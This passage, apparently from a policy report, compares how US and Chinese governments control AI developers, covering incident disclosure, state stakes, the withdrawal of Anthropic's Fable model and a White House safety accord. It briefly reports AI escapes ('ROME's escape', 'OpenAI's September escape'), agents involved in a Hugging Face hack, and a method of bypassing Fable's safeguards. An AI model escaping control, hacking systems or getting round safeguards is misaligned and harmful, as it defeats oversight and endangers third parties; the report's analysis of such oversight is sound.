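| DeepSeek's database, 2025 | Probably, under privacy law | Wiz | Little after DeepSeek secured it |
| ROME's escape, 2025 | None clear | Its developers | The published account |
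| Hugging Face hack, 2026 | None under SB 53, according to the state | OpenAI | Some logs, through investigators OpenAI chose |
| OpenAI's September escape, 2026 | Probably none under SB 53 | OpenAI | OpenAI's technical report |

In all five cases, the public learned of the incident from someone with no clear legal duty to publish it. Reporting an incident to the authorities doesn't necessarily inform the public. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that companies' incident reports under the law are exempt from public-records requests, and that California publishes only a combined, anonymized summary each year. Companies can also redact the safety documents they have to publish, though they must describe and justify what they remove.

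There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. Publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers, and a company that expects its report to be made public may write a less candid one. But delaying publication until a flaw is fixed is different from never disclosing how the company handled it.

The investigation of the Hugging Face hack shows how a company can limit outside checks even when it invites them. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, study only the activity from June 26 to July 13, although it had detected irregular activity in May. According to Mission Local, the researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had investigated the incident. They could explain what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner. The assessors OpenAI took on in November may see more, within limits the company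 has agreed with them.

Employees can sometimes fill this gap, but they risk their jobs. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information. The Associated Press reported that the three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the complaint was about how he had communicated with METR, which he regarded as part of his job.

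OpenAI denied that the firings had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Outsiders would need to see the messages and the company's policies to decide who is right. The three researchers said in a letter that they feared OpenAI's communications about the firings had already discouraged open disagreement over safety.

SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, but mainly when they report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. That list does not include outside evaluators such as METR. Late amendments also removed protections for contractors, which *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticizes among other changes.

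Chinese employees can also report incidents to the state. The CAC's incident measures encourage individuals to report cybersecurity incidents, and a Party member could raise a concern through the company's Party organization. Both kinds of report go to officials, who have no duty to inform the public.

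## How governments hold power over Western developers

Chinese state ownership, direct pressure and content rules all have Western counterparts. The US government also holds golden shares, and in June 2026 one of its departments took two frontier models off the market by letter. Party organizations have no Western counterpart, because no American or European law requires a company to support a branch of the governing party.

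### Who controls Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's founders control most shareholder votes through a single share. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that the seven co-founders hold this share through a joint company. The share carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything but no claim on profits. If most of the founders can't agree, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the board through another single share, and the founders can decide the remaining seats through theirs.

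The seven founders each own about 240 million ordinary shares, which together make up roughly 10% of the company. Their combined stake will fall to about 2% once they have given away the 80% they pledged, but they will keep their 50.1% of the vote. Amazon and Google hold shares that carry no votes except where the law requires them, so their position is much like Tencent's at DeepSeek.

No government appoints the trust's members, and they don't answer to Washington. The four current members may have informal ties to it, since they include Ben Bernanke, a former head of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs CNAS, the think tank that wants rapid government assessments of Chinese models.

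The attorneys general of California and Delaware won safety conditions from OpenAI without owning any shares. They could have opposed the company's October 2025 restructuring, and they used that position to bargain. Under the resulting terms, directors may not weigh shareholders' profits when they decide safety questions, and a safety committee at the OpenAI Foundation can halt the release of a model. The foundation is a nonprofit that appoints OpenAI's directors and can remove them. It held about 26% of the company after the restructuring, slightly less than Microsoft. No one has reported a Chinese state investor winning a comparable safety condition.

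### Government stakes, from US Steel to OpenAI

When Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel in June 2025, the US government demanded a golden share in exchange for approving the deal. That September, US Steel planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. The Wall Street Journal reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that President Trump would use the golden share to prevent this. The company dropped the plan.

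There is no comparable public record of a state director blocking a decision at Weibo or ByteDance. This doesn't prove that American officials use such powers more often, because newspapers are much more likely to report a dispute over a steel plant in Illinois than one inside a Beijing subsidiary.

The US government got much more equity in the Intel deal, but much less say in the company's decisions. In August 2025 it converted grants for chip factories into a 9.9% stake at $20.47 a share, according to Tom's Hardware. A speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* said the government was Intel's largest shareholder and that there had been about 30 such deals.

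| Company | Government holder | Economic stake | Main rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Steel | United States | None | One director; consent needed to close certain plants, move production abroad or leave Pittsburgh |
| Intel | United States | 9.9% at purchase | No board seat; votes with Intel's board on most matters |
| Weibo's subsidiary Weimeng | CAC-linked fund | 1% | One of three directors; veto over some content matters and financings |
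| DeepSeek | National AI fund | About 0.4%, probably | Votes; no reported board seat or veto |

None of the American deals so far involves a frontier AI developer, though OpenAI has proposed such a deal. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, first suggested a government stake to the administration in early 2025. On June 2, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill that would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in stock, on the largest AI companies (Fortune, 2026). Tom's Hardware describes the stock as voting shares. The bill would therefore give a public fund far more power over OpenAI than any Chinese state body has through its shares in DeepSeek or Moonshot. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

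Trump preferred voluntary stakes. In early July, Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported that OpenAI was in very preliminary talks about giving the government a 5% stake and hoped other developers would give a similar share. A few days later, PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported that Anthropic had held no such talks. No outlet has reported a completed deal with either company since.

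A stake could make the government a weaker regulator. OpenAI was reportedly seeking money in September at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, which would make a 5% stake worth $70 billion. If officials delayed a model and OpenAI's value fell by a tenth, the government would lose $7 billion on paper. Zhang (2026), a law professor who earlier studied China's golden shares, warns in *China, US strategies on AI sovereignty starkly different* that a government with a stake might hesitate to intervene over safety, competition or content. This applies to China too. The CAC doesn't profit directly from the national AI fund's investments, but the CAC and the fund both belong to a party-state that wants DeepSeek to succeed.

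### Two models withdrawn and one held back

The US government had no stake in Anthropic when it forced the company to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that a June 12 directive barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company switched the models off for everyone, presumably because it couldn't quickly check each user's nationality.

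The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said this method had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. It complied with the order but objected publicly the same day, arguing that such a standard would halt new releases by every frontier developer.

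Outsiders can't tell whether the order was an overreaction, because Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger and the government has never published its evidence. A bypass that found only minor flaws in one test might also find worse ones in another.

The directive's legal basis is also uncertain. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the most likely basis as a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department privately notify a company by letter that it needs an export license for activities that may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The department regularly sends these letters to chip exporters about particular Chinese customers, but an order covering every foreigner in the world had no precedent.

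| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2 | Trump signs an executive order that plans a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department's directive reaches Anthropic, which withdraws both models |
| June 26 | Some trusted American organizations regain access to Mythos 5; OpenAI confirms limits on GPT-5.6 |
| June 30 | The government lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores access |
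| Early August | Leading developers agree to the framework, which stays unpublished |

Lutnick wrote that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). He may have meant only better safeguards against hacking. But the phrase is vague enough to cover political demands as well, and a Chinese official could use the same phrase about Chinese interests.

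OpenAI accepted limits on a model release without a public order. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that, under pressure from the administration, the company at first released its GPT-5.6 models only to government-vetted organizations. OpenAI said it didn't think this should become the long-term default, but that cooperating was the best way to reach wider access. The government's request must have been hard to refuse after what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier.

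News of the 5% stake came out six days after OpenAI confirmed the limits. Altman had raised the idea more than a year earlier, so despite the timing, it can't have begun as an offer of equity in return for an easier release of GPT-5.6. The dispute over the model may still have made a deal more attractive to him.

The June executive order says it authorizes no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out. Critics from different political camps think the government has created a licensing system anyway. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), whose author had already argued this when Trump signed the order, cites the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as confirmation. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a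 De Facto Licensing System* argued the same after the August framework. A developer that ignores the framework breaks no law but risks receiving a letter like the one Anthropic received.

### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a short agreement on safety controls. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign.

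*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, during training and deployment, and keep the models from hacking other systems. An internal team and an outside auditor should each check that these controls work. An independent board committee should oversee the process and make sure the company fixes any problems.

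The accord had no dates at first. In early December the companies agreed to the following, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
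| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who hasn't started work, because the accord sets no date for the audit itself. The accord also creates no legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) interprets it as a formal endorsement of self-regulation. However, the accord mentions possible future laws, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

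The accord names the severe risks that China's national standard leaves out, and it doesn't mention political content, which the standard covers. But unlike the standard, it sets no pass marks.

### Rules on what models say

The nearest American counterpart to a political standard for models is the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which Trump signed in July 2025. The order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and "ideologically neutral." Truth-seeking models should put accuracy first and acknowledge uncertainty, while neutral models should not favor "dogmas," of which the order's main example is diversity, equity and inclusion.

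The order defines neutrality in a partisan way, since the only threats to neutrality it names are ideas associated with the American left. But it applies only to what the government buys. If a model fails the test, the company can still sell it to other customers or build a separate version for federal agencies. A company that breaks the terms of its contract can lose the contract and have to pay the cost of shutting the model down.

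Procurement rules can still affect the models the public uses. Maintaining a separate government version costs more, so a company might instead adjust its only model to suit a large federal customer. Comparing a company's public models from before and after it won a contract could reveal such a change, although it would be hard to rule out ordinary updates as the cause, as it is with DeepSeek.

European governments restrict some speech that American law protects. Holocaust denial, for example, is a crime in France and Germany. In November 2025, Paris prosecutors began investigating posts in which xAI's chatbot Grok cast doubt on the use of gas chambers at Auschwitz, so a model's answers can expose its developer to criminal investigation in Europe.

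The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on illegal content online, relies on other EU and national laws to define what is illegal. Platforms must act when they learn of such content, but the Act forbids governments from requiring them to monitor everything users post. Services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce risks such as the spread of illegal material. In January 2026 the European Commission began investigating whether X had done this properly before adding Grok's features, which users had exploited to make sexual images of real people.

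The Act applies less clearly to a standalone chatbot than to a social network, because its rules for hosting companies cover material that users supply. A chatbot with a web search function may count as a search engine instead.

| | China's Interim Measures | US order on "woke AI" | EU Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Generative AI services for the mainland public | Language models that federal agencies buy | Online intermediaries, with the heaviest duties on the largest platforms and search engines |
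| Standard | Uphold core socialist values and avoid banned content | Truth-seeking and ideological neutrality | Act against content that other laws make illegal |
| Official approval before public release | Yes, for services that can influence opinion | No | No |
| Main penalty | Warning, order to correct, or suspension | Loss of the contract and shutdown costs | Fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover |

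The European penalty is financially the harshest of the three. The maximum fine for a company with $50 billion in annual turnover would be $3 billion, while the CAC's 44 fines against Weibo in 2021 totaled about $2 million. The CAC's greater power is that it can keep a service from launching, which would cost a start-up far more than a fine.

The larger difference is in what a model can legally say. Suppose Lantern offers a chatbot in Shanghai, Berlin and Chicago, and a user in each city asks for a poem mocking the country's leader. No general rule on AI models forbids the poem in Berlin or Chicago, though German law on insults sets some limits. In Shanghai, the poem could count as harming the country's image, and Lantern would have to train its model to avoid such answers before launching it.

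The Oversight Board's results fit this difference, since Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every protest flyer about Trump that the Board requested. But both models predate the administration's direct interventions of 2026, so the tests can't show whether its pressure on developers has since had an effect.

### What can stop a government

Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to give the military unrestricted use of its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, which effectively barred defense contractors from using its technology. A federal court in California ruled on August 27 that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

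That ruling came about six months after the designation. The order against Fable lasted less than three weeks, so a court moving at that pace would have ruled long after the order ended. Judges can temporarily block an order sooner, but they are often reluctant to do so when the government cites national security. Courts therefore protect a developer better against a lasting penalty than against a short, sudden withdrawal.

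A company fined by the European Commission can appeal to the EU's courts, which don't answer to the Commission. Chinese companies can also sue government agencies, but Party committees work inside the courts, and no frontier developer is known to have challenged a CAC decision on its model.

Legislatures matter mainly because they decide what powers officials have. Just Security argues that a president can't create a mandatory permit system for AI without a law from Congress, and that the courts would quickly stop an attempt. But the Fable order had a similar effect on two models, probably under a law that Congress had passed with weapons in mind. Congress could narrow that law but hasn't. California's and New York's legislatures have acted on their own, which no Chinese province could do against the central leadership's wishes.

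Journalists uncovered the limits on GPT-5.6 before OpenAI confirmed them, but they have had less success with the August framework. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that companies had agreed to a text the public couldn't see. In September, a coalition asked Trump to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing. The Chinese content standard is more transparent in this one respect, because anyone can read its question counts and pass marks, though not the CAC's own test questions.

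Public filings are more dependable than leaks because a company that misleads investors can face lawsuits. Anthropic's filing shows who casts the controlling vote, and Weibo, which is listed in New York, discloses a state fund's veto over its subsidiary. Filings are less useful for detecting informal pressure, because an official's phone call may never appear in one, whether in the US or China.

Rivals provide a weaker check. Anthropic pointed to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to argue that the government was treating Fable unfairly, and customers who lost access to Fable could switch to another model. But competition also helps officials, because a government can turn to a more willing supplier when one refuses its terms. When the Commerce Department stopped Fable, Anthropic's competitors had little commercial reason to defend it.

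### Converging, or different in kind?

The case that the American and Chinese approaches are converging has become stronger since 2025. Both governments now take stakes in strategic companies, review models before release and intervene without publishing their reasons. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls the American approach a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules. The James Madison Institute argues that review before release gives the White House leverage over models' answers, because a company can't earn money from a model until officials approve its release. Officials could start with demands about hacking and later make demands about how models answer political questions.

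The Fable and GPT-5.6 cases support the first part of this argument, because American officials were able to withdraw or delay a frontier model without owning shares in its developer. The difference between the two systems is therefore not one of state control in China and private control in the United States.

There is less evidence that the administration uses this power to control political content. The known reason for the Fable order was that safeguards on hacking could be bypassed, and the accord deals with severe risks. The order on "woke AI" concerns political content, but only in federal purchasing. No public record shows the administration holding back a model because of its political answers, whereas the CAC's procedure always includes political questions.

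Zhang makes a different argument against convergence, based on what each government wants from its investments. In the United States, politicians mainly talk about sharing AI's profits with the public. In China, she argues, the state manages companies somewhat like a large digital platform manages the businesses on it, and invests in DeepSeek so that DeepSeek's models will create demand for Chinese chips. She probably overstates the contrast. The US government bought a stake in Intel partly to keep advanced chipmaking in the country, which is much the same aim. DeepSeek had also begun adapting its models to Huawei's chips before the fund invested.

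The companies' freedom to object is better evidence of a difference in kind. Within hours of the June order, Anthropic called it a misunderstanding. It also fought the Pentagon in court, and it still listed its shares in November. OpenAI criticized the process while going along with it. Alibaba Cloud, by contrast, accepted the blame when MIIT punished it over Log4j. ByteDance did not publicly criticize the CAC's rules when it told users that Doubao's custom agents were shutting down.

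This difference depends on American institutions continuing to work, and companies may already censor themselves. A developer waiting for the government to clear its next model has a reason not to discuss the last dispute, and perhaps to make the model less critical of the president. This is hard to check because the framework is unpublished. If it sets conditions only on hacking and weapons, publishing it would considerably weaken the case for convergence.
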